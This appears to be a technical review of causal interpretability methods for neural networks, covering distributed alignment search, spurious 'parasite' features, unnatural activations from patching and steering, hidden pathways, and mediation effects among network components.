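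Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction may be genuine even if later layers do not use part of it. Suppose a layer computes h = (x, x) and the output is y = h₂. The layer stores x along (1, 1), and patching along that direction gives a correct account of the network even though h₁ does not affect the output. The argument is right, but further tests distinguish this case from the illusion. Copying h₂ alone or the whole vector also changes the output here, but not in the dormant network.

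They also argued that an explanation from DAS is useful if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, consider the dispute resolved once each side states its aims. Stating the aims is not enough, because the two aims support different claims. In the dormant network, patching along (1, 1) controls the output, but x does not reach the output through this layer on ordinary runs.

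### Many explanations for one network

Suppose that a search avoids dormant paths. It may still find a great many matches. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, including:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

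Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas up to a depth of three. Their network is small enough for a computer to check every part, so they could list the explanations that pass the usual tests.

They first took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, at least one for each algorithm. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from the 85 circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own). The neurons in each circuit could stand for logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

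Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

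Méloux and colleagues treat any two of these explanations as incompatible if they differ in algorithm or location. But different locations do not always conflict, because when one layer passes a variable on to the next, both layers contain it. Different algorithms are harder to reconcile because they seem to describe different steps, but if both have an IIA of 100%, both correctly predict the result of every swap they cover. The same was true of the two sets of coordinates for the two-activation layer in the last section. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms.

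Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough for a researcher who wants a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard: an explanation must account for all the network's states and show that whatever it leaves out has no causal role. More demanding tasks may also help. When they trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it rules out few alternative explanations. These counts may therefore overstate the problem for networks with richer tasks, though nobody has shown that it goes away.

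### Any network, any algorithm

The number of matches also depends on how flexible the alignment map is. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer.
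3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector in that layer makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The match covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the swaps that DAS uses.

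The proof builds a map φ that works like a lookup table. For example, the XNOR task has 16 possible inputs, and the layer can have two coordinates, one for B₁ and one spare. By assumption 2, each input has its own activation vector, so the input numbers can label the vectors. The map φ sends the vector of input i to the pair (i, i). Replacing the B₁ coordinate with the one from source input j then gives (j, i), which identifies both inputs.

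No ordinary run produces a pair with two different numbers, so the researcher can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. For each of the 240 such pairs (j, i), the researcher works out the circuit's answer when the base is input i and B₁ comes from input j. By Assumption 3, some activation vector makes the network give this answer, and the researcher has φ⁻¹ send (j, i) to that vector. Each pair needs a different vector to keep φ invertible. This is always possible because the swaps use only countably many vectors and uncountably many are available. With these choices, the IIA is 100%.

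This construction does not depend on how the network solves the task. The researcher would fill in the table differently for a different algorithm. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and extends φ to all other activation vectors.

A theorem that such a map exists does not show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can transform activations nonlinearly and still has an exact inverse. They tested it on hierarchical equality, a version of the two-pair task in which each object is a list of four numbers. In a trained network, rotations matched the algorithm with two equality variables much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the variables were located.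 The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. They used a simple algorithm for the Mary and John sentences, with one intermediate variable that records which of the two names is repeated. On models with random weights, IIA reached 100% at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map its IIA was nearly perfect before and after that point. The alignment map had supplied the skill that the network lacked. The theorem does not guarantee this result for the untrained models, because they violate assumption 5.

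With rotations, IIA on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This is a reason to trust simple maps more, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. IIA with rotations also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so rotations too may perform part of the task themselves.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but a more flexible map may appear to find a variable even if the network does not store it. Researchers who trained probes had a similar, unresolved argument about how complex a probe should be. The dilemma is more serious if networks often store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols this way, but they knew of no causal variable that a large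 pretrained language model stores non-linearly.

### Triviality arguments and generalisation

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever one can map the system's states onto the program's states. By that definition, a rock would run a program if one could label the rock's successive states with those of the program. These objections are called triviality arguments because they argue that the definition makes it trivially true that something runs a program.

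David Chalmers answered the earlier triviality arguments by requiring the mapping to pair parts of the system with parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because its mappings also give the correct results for interventions.

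Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that, if the class of maps is unrestricted, the network in a minimal sense implements every algorithm for the task, because the map does provide control over the network's output. But they say that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining the network's behaviour. People who study a network or a child usually want to know what it will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether these two answers agree. If she uses the XNOR algorithm, she should manage the same task with arrows in place of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she uses a lookup table built from shapes and faces, it won't help her with arrows, because it has no entries for them.

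A map that captures how the network works should therefore also succeed on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. The Pythia experiments also support their view. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low.

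But the ordinary test in those experiments also used new sentences, and the maps passed it, so it matters how different the new inputs are. Geiger and colleagues also say that the artificial maps were strikingly hard to learn, but this is true of only one algorithm in the equality experiments. That algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50%. For the other algorithms, training found the maps without much trouble.

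### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps excludes lookup tables, but linear maps can still produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that needs only a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which controls some aspect of the output. If a map combines them into one feature, swapping that feature makes the output follow the input group, even if the network never connects the two directions.

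Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. They then test the nonsensical hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

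Write g for the new neuron and n for the direction that controls the verb, and suppose the model chooses "are" whenever n is above 0. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take "is". For a single coordinate, a swap under any invertible linear map has the form

h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w

The swap reads from the two inputs along the vector r and writes into the base along w. These vectors can differ as long as r·w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap reads only gender but writes to both gender and number. If "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, the difference in gender is 2 and the new state is (−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1). The model now outputs "are". Swaps between two masculine or two feminine subjects change nothing.

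In the dormant network, patching produced a state that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Here it produces (1, 1), the same state that "the women" produces, so checking for unnatural states would not reveal a problem. Sutter and colleagues regard the dormant path as a special case of a parasite feature. A parasite can use a steering direction that is active on ordinary inputs and a discriminative direction that the model uses for something else.

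A rotation is more restricted because it must read and write along the same direction. With r and w both equal to (1, 1)/√2, the same swap gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between the two verbs. If the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, the rotation would reach (0, 1), and the model would output "are". So rotations can also find parasites, but the input groups must be further apart.

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind of map. For linear maps, the two directions must exist and must not be parallel, and some amplification of the difference between groups must be suitable. Suppose gender values are more than 1 from zero and vary by at most 0.2 within a gender. Number values are all 1 from zero, and the verb is certain once they are more than 0.5 from zero. A swap between genders has to move n by at least 1.5, which requires an amplification of at least 0.75. A swap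 within a gender must move n by less than 0.5, so the amplification has to be below 2.5. Any value in this range works, and the range widens as the values within each gender vary less.

Sutter and colleagues looked in real models for features that pass the intervention test although the network does not use them. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to make verb number follow subject gender in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Since verb number does not follow subject gender in the model's ordinary runs, they measured how much each swap raised the odds of the target verb. The map had a strong effect across layers, larger than that of rotations.

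In Qwen2-1.5b, another language model, the more flexible map raised the odds about 17-fold in its best layer, compared with about 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations raised the odds about 13-fold and the more flexible map about 12-fold. Plain DAS can therefore produce a sizeable effect for a rule that no competent model of English follows.

Unlike the gender rule, the hypothesis in the second experiment was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might record that the last digits sum to more than 9 and carry a one. If so, copying this "carry" variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems, yet earlier researchers could not find the variable with rotations. A search with the slightly more flexible map found it at layer 20.

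Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by n, for each n from 1 to 9, although no sensible method of addition does this. The IIA was at least 96.6% for every n, so a high IIA for 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this feature to carry.

They also deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 on average. The model's accuracy hardly depends on the plane, though the drop is slightly larger than expected by chance. Sutter and colleagues add that other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion, so a small drop does not prove that the model doesn't use the plane.

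Another check is to plot the output across the plane. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over it and recorded the output at each. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations for each kind of input already lay in the region that produces the output for that kind. For gender and the carry, the activations for the two kinds of input differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, so the activations did not lie in the regions that were supposed to match them.

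Another experiment weakens the reply from generalisation. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the sentiment a model reports for a sentence depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment. The model should judge "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" by its adjectives. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swapping the category still made the target sentiment 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. Such a map can generalise to new words if the model already groups those words in the same way.

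The theory's weak point is its definition of a parasite, which joins two directions that are "causally independent". Sutter and colleagues concede that they use this term informally. In the gender case, English grammar settles whether the directions are independent. The addition case is less certain, because later layers might convert the carry direction into a change of the tens digit by a non-linear route that the plot would not show. Sutter and colleagues also say that finding a parasite does not rule out a real carry variable elsewhere in the model.

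### What a high score supports

A high IIA is good evidence that a particular edit controls the output on inputs like those in the test. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network. To claim that the network itself uses the feature, a researcher also has to show that the score depends on what the network has learned and that the edit works through the pathway the network normally uses.

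For the first of these, the most informative comparisons use the same kind of map, the same amount of training data and the same number of coordinates. One comparison replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Another keeps the network and replaces the algorithm with an absurd one, as in the addition experiment. If the real hypothesis scores 97% and the absurd one scores 96%, the 97% is very weak evidence for the real hypothesis. A wide gap is better evidence, although it cannot exclude a parasite that happens to suit the real hypothesis. Tests on new kinds of input also help, especially when the algorithm's predictions differ from those based on familiar groupings of words.

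For the second, the researcher can patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and test whether deleting the feature hurts ordinary performance. These checks take little compute, and the first two reveal the dormant path in GPT-2. An unused feature whose steering direction is normally active may pass them, so the researcher should also check whether each ordinary input already lies in the region that produces its output.

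A low score is hard to interpret too, because a rotation may fail either when the variable does not exist or when the network stores it non-linearly. The algorithm that copies the first object scored only about 50%, but further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggested that the layer did contain the information and that their map was too weak to use it.

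## What if the replacement creates a state the network never produces?

The measured effect is still a fact about the network, because the later layers compute an output from whatever vector they receive. But the output may depend on parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs, as with the dormant path in GPT-2. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) warned in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that overwriting activations directly tends to break the correlations between them, which can create values that no input could produce and give misleading results. They proposed changing the compressed code of an autoencoder instead, which they hoped would preserve the correlations.

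### Why mixing two natural activations can leave the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius 5 around (0, 0). The source (5, 0) and the base (0, 5) both lie on the edge. Copying the first activation from the source into the base gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, √50 ≈ 7.07 from the centre. Each activation can naturally be 5, but the network never produces both values together for that class.

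Other shapes have the same problem. Grant and colleagues prove that every such swap stays inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, a condition much like positivity. A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

The theorem guarantees that some swaps produce vectors outside the natural set, and the shape of that set determines how many. If natural vectors fill the disc evenly, a swap between two random ones produces a vector outside it only about 9% of the time. If they lie on a thin ring, almost every swap produces a vector outside the ring, and if the two activations are always equal, every swap that changes the vector takes it outside the set.

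Copying the whole vector from a source run avoids the problem within that vector, but the vector may still not match what the skip connections and the other tokens carry over from the base run.

### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three methods using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations.

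In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues added the difference between two conditions' average activations to activations from 100 contexts. They also passed 2,000 activations from the same model through a sparse autoencoder. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they examined 1,000 swaps made with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. All three methods exceeded the baseline, and the autoencoder did so just by reconstructing the activations, with no unit changed. They say this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

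Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, also found that autoencoder reconstructions are unusual. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and natural activations was 1.99, while the distance between two samples of natural activations was 0.22.

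Other edits change the activations much less. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the size of the changes from steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3, a family of language models. The edited vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11 between trials. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.99, but the natural range was 0.997 to 1.000, so some edits may have fallen outside it. Better evidence comes from edits at the next token, which moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence. General disruption would not explain this difference, although an unused pathway at one token could.

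*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies a stricter standard by testing whether any prompt would produce the steered activations. Trying every prompt is impossible, so the researchers used prompts containing many examples and a method for recovering prompts from activations. The results suggest that no such prompt exists. But the test requires an exact match, so even a tiny edit with no effect on the output would probably fail it.

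### A unit that is silent on every natural input

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how an edit can give the right answer by the wrong route. The vector h has four entries and feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit answers "class A" if the score u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0, and "class B" otherwise. There are two natural vectors in each class:

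| Natural vector | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit is silent on all four. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to each class B vector gives:

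| Edited vector | h′ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to class A, as a researcher would hope. For B1, the whole score comes from u₃ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The edit has activated a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention.

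Only B1 fits Grant and colleagues' description of the edit as crossing the decision boundary solely through this pathway. For B2, u₃ stays inactive, and u₁ = 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, the same value as for A1. But the edited B2 activates u₁ through a combination of inputs found in neither class A vector, since part of the sum comes from h₄, which is 0 in both.

Distance would not reveal the difference between the two cases. Each edited vector is about 0.87 from the nearest natural vector.

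Grant and colleagues also moved the edited B1 to the nearest mixture of A1 and A2. The answer returned to class B, which they took as confirmation that the hidden pathway had caused the change. But the nearest mixture for both edited vectors is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, while every other mixture of A1 and A2 scores above 0. Edited B2 therefore also returns to class B, although it never used the hidden pathway. A better test is to hold u₃ at its natural value of 0, which lowers the score of edited B1 to 0 and leaves that of edited B2 at 0.25.

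### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway can also have an effect that a test misses because it appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit with a third class and a signal v that comes from the context:

score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u₃ + v − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. The natural vector A1 and the edited B1 have the same scores for A and B, both 0.25, but different scores for C:

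| Context signal v | C score, natural A1 | Answer | C score, edited B1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | A | −0.5 | A |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.5 | C |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | C | 1 | C |

A researcher who tested only with v = 0 would see the edit work perfectly. With v between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited run outputs C, but the natural run outputs A. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts but acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

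### When an unnatural state does no harm

An edit can move an activation a long way without affecting anything that follows. In the circuit above, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to h leaves the inputs of all three units unchanged:

0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0

2 − 5 + 3 = 0

The second unit's only input is h₂, which the edit does not change. Adding this vector a thousand times would move the activations far outside their natural distribution, but the output would stay the same. The directions that a layer's weights map to zero form its null space. An edit in the null space doesn't undermine a claim about what the whole layer computes, but it could mislead someone studying the separate contributions of h₁ and h₄ to u₁, because those change.

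Divergence can also be harmless when the later layers depend only on which side of a decision boundary a value falls. Suppose b is 1 when a is low and 3 when a is high, and the later layers use only the sign of b. Writing b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a new combination, but the output stays the same because both values of b are positive.

Whether an edit is harmful therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. In the circuit, do(h = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)) is a valid intervention that produces the answer "class A", which is enough for someone who only wants to control the output. It does not show that the circuit ordinarily recognises class A through u₃. Some experiments create an unnatural state deliberately, because checking that later layers ignore a direction requires varying it.

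### Testing for hidden pathways

The *reward-lens* library already tries to separate harmful from harmless divergence. It estimates the average and covariance of each component's natural activations, then measures how far an edited activation is from that average relative to the natural spread. It labels an edit with a distance above 2 "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score, and "harmless" if the effect is smaller. This rule would label a large effect pernicious even if it came through the normal pathway, as with edited B2. The threshold of 2 is also doubtful for long vectors. Under the stated formula, a typical natural activation with 768 normally distributed dimensions has a distance of about 28, so the library would flag nearly every activation of that length unless it rescales the distance.

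Such tests are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which successes in a real network used the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways. They tested four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, on matching a verb to its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Each planted unit responds only when activity in a later layer goes beyond anything the test prompts produce, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. Liu and Chen then ran each intervention with the planted units on and off. An intervention that succeeded only with the units on had worked through the wrong mechanism.

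Their own test, the hidden-pathway contribution, refines the test of holding u₃ at 0. It limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The table below gives the probability that each test scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance level. The ranges in the table cover all four models and both tasks.

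| Test | Planted pathway pushes neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron stays in its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activity towards natural examples | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because that test measures exactly the kind of activity that planted pathways create. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, no test worked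 reliably across models and tasks.

DAS tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons outside their range supplied more than half of the preference for the answer in 81–100% of DAS successes. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, they did so in at most 7% of successes. Liu and Chen deliberately made the planted pathways powerful, so these figures do not measure how often real networks contain such pathways.

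Liu and Chen also looked for signs of hidden pathways in the unmodified models. Among successful interventions by standard methods, at most 0.8% in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The same criterion had detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes through planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those through pathways that kept them in range. The low rate is therefore good evidence against out-of-range pathways, but almost no evidence against in-range ones. The exception came when they barred DAS from the direction it normally found and from the main direction of natural variation, and 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion. They call these candidates, since later layers may react to the limits and distort the result.

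### Training edits to stay natural

Instead of checking edits afterwards, researchers can train the alignment map to produce more natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, and average them to get a target h*. The loss penalises the edited vector h′ for being far from the target or pointing in a different direction:

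loss = ½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

Adding a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic test with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied a version of the loss to the causal dimensions alone and compared it with ordinary DAS training:

| Training | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
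| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The two maps had nearly the same IIA, although one produced activations that were much less natural. The difference mattered in tests on classes with different spacing, where the map trained with the new loss did better.

The method needs natural examples of every intended combination. If no input produces a combination, the method has no target for it. The Boundless DAS data contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more inputs. An average of natural vectors may also be unnatural, like the class A average that the small circuit assigns to class B. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller.

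Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. They tested this on the pronoun task in GPT-2, with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. The penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty reduced false successes but did not remove them. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% for one kind of pathway but only from 34.5% to 30% for another, and at least 92% of the remaining successes relied on planted pathways.

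### Projecting edits and following curves

Another approach is to edit the activation and then move it back towards natural activations. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind that generates images by removing noise, on one billion activations. To correct an edited activation, they mix it with random noise and let the model remove the noise in 20 steps. When the steered concept was equally strong, the corrected edits produced more fluent text than the uncorrected ones.

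The largest diffusion model has 3.3 billion parameters, for a language model with one billion, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on a single GPU. The diffusion model also treats each token's activation separately, so it cannot check whether an edit fits the rest of the sentence. In a causal study, the correction changes parts of the vector that the researcher did not choose, and it may change the feature's value too. The researcher would have to measure the feature again and count the correction as part of the intervention.

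If the natural activations for a concept form a known curve, an edit can follow that curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. A straight line between two distant days cuts across the middle of the loop, where there are no natural activations. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared steps along the curve with steps along the straight line.

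Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the output probabilities were from those of ordinary runs, averaged over each path:

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

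They then worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that curved paths have a similar advantage in steering a model's predictions towards a target distribution.

These results are good evidence that the curve matters to the output, but edited B1 shows that natural outputs alone do not prove that an edit used the normal pathway. The method also requires a concept whose values have a known arrangement. Moving along the curve changes everything that varies with the weekday in the average activations, so the measured effect is the combined effect of all those changes. Points between two averages are interpolations, and the network may never produce them.

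### Changing the input instead

The surest way to get a state that the network can produce is to change the input and let the network compute the state, as Bleher does. Each step makes the smallest change to the input that moves the chosen neurons' activations towards zero at equal rates. The network therefore produces every intermediate state from some input, though perhaps not an ordinary one.

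The drawback is that the other neurons can change as well. Many input paths would lower the same neurons, and the smallest-step rule is one way to choose among them. The search can also get stuck where a ReLU unit switches on or off, even if a suitable input exists elsewhere. The method would be harder to apply to text than to the two-dimensional inputs in Bleher's experiments, because words cannot change by small amounts.

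Keeping a state natural also conflicts with isolating a cause. In the coin network, we can tell whether the output uses h only from a run in which h differs from the coin, and no input produces such a run. To separate two quantities that always occur together, an experimenter has to create an unnatural state and then check which pathways it activates.

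## Does a measured effect still hold when other parts of the network change?

It may not. A replacement leaves every other equation of the network intact, but the size of an effect can still depend on the state of other components. Suppose an output y depends on two components, a and b, which are 1 when active and 0 otherwise:

| Equation | Both active | Only b active | Only a active | Neither active |
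|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows are the circuits from the comparison of noising and denoising. With the maximum, switching off either component alone leaves the output unchanged. With the product, switching off either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2 even though the output can only fall by 1. The separate effects add up to the joint effect only for the average. The equation for y stays the same throughout.

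The interaction between two features is the output with both active, minus the two outputs with only one active, plus the output with neither active. If each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the interaction is −1 when the output is their maximum, 1 when it is their product and 0 when it is their average.

### Redundant causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares the first row to an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if Suzy had missed.

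Removing one component at a time can give misleading results even when the components are only approximately redundant. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input t of a unit that computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With both active, t is 8 and the unit outputs 0.9997. Removing one neuron lowers the output to 0.982, a drop of about 0.02, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who keeps only components with large individual effects would discard both neurons.

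Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, since researchers can often remove many of a network's weights with little loss of performance. But Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. Usually, several components each contribute part of an effect, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Backup components, which act when others fail, were already known, and Mueller treats them as preemption. According to Mueller, removing components one at a time would reveal the main component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would hide the main component too.

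One remedy is to test the effect of switching components on, as denoising does, as well as off. Another is to remove the components already found and search again. Testing every combination is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention blocks. They form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

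Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches the outcome. In a patching experiment, the cause is the change from a corrupted input x′ to a clean input x, and the mediator is the component M that the researcher patches. Write M(x′) for the component's activation on the corrupted input, and Y(x, M(x′)) for the output on the clean input with that activation written in. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use these definitions:

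total effect: TE = Y(x) − Y(x′)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

pure direct effect: PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

Noising a component measures its natural indirect effect, and denoising it measures its pure indirect effect. The difference between the two is the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

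This is the same contrast as in the example with a and b, with b replaced by the bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through M. For an attention head, the bypass is the skip connection and the other heads in the layer. For a latent feature, it also includes the rest of the activation vector. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, so the interaction belongs to neither route alone. Noising counts the whole interaction as part of the component's effect.

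The names of these effects vary between papers. Pearl's original natural indirect effect, defined in 2001, is the one that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure, following VanderWeele. McGrath and colleagues instead treat the component itself as the cause. Its total effect is the change in the output when a researcher overwrites it and lets later components respond, and its direct effect is the change when all other components keep their ordinary values. Apart from the sign, a noising run therefore measures both the natural indirect effect of the input through a component and the total effect of that component.

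### When the interaction is negligible

INT is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both inputs, or if the later layers simply add their effects. When the output is a smooth function of the activations, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

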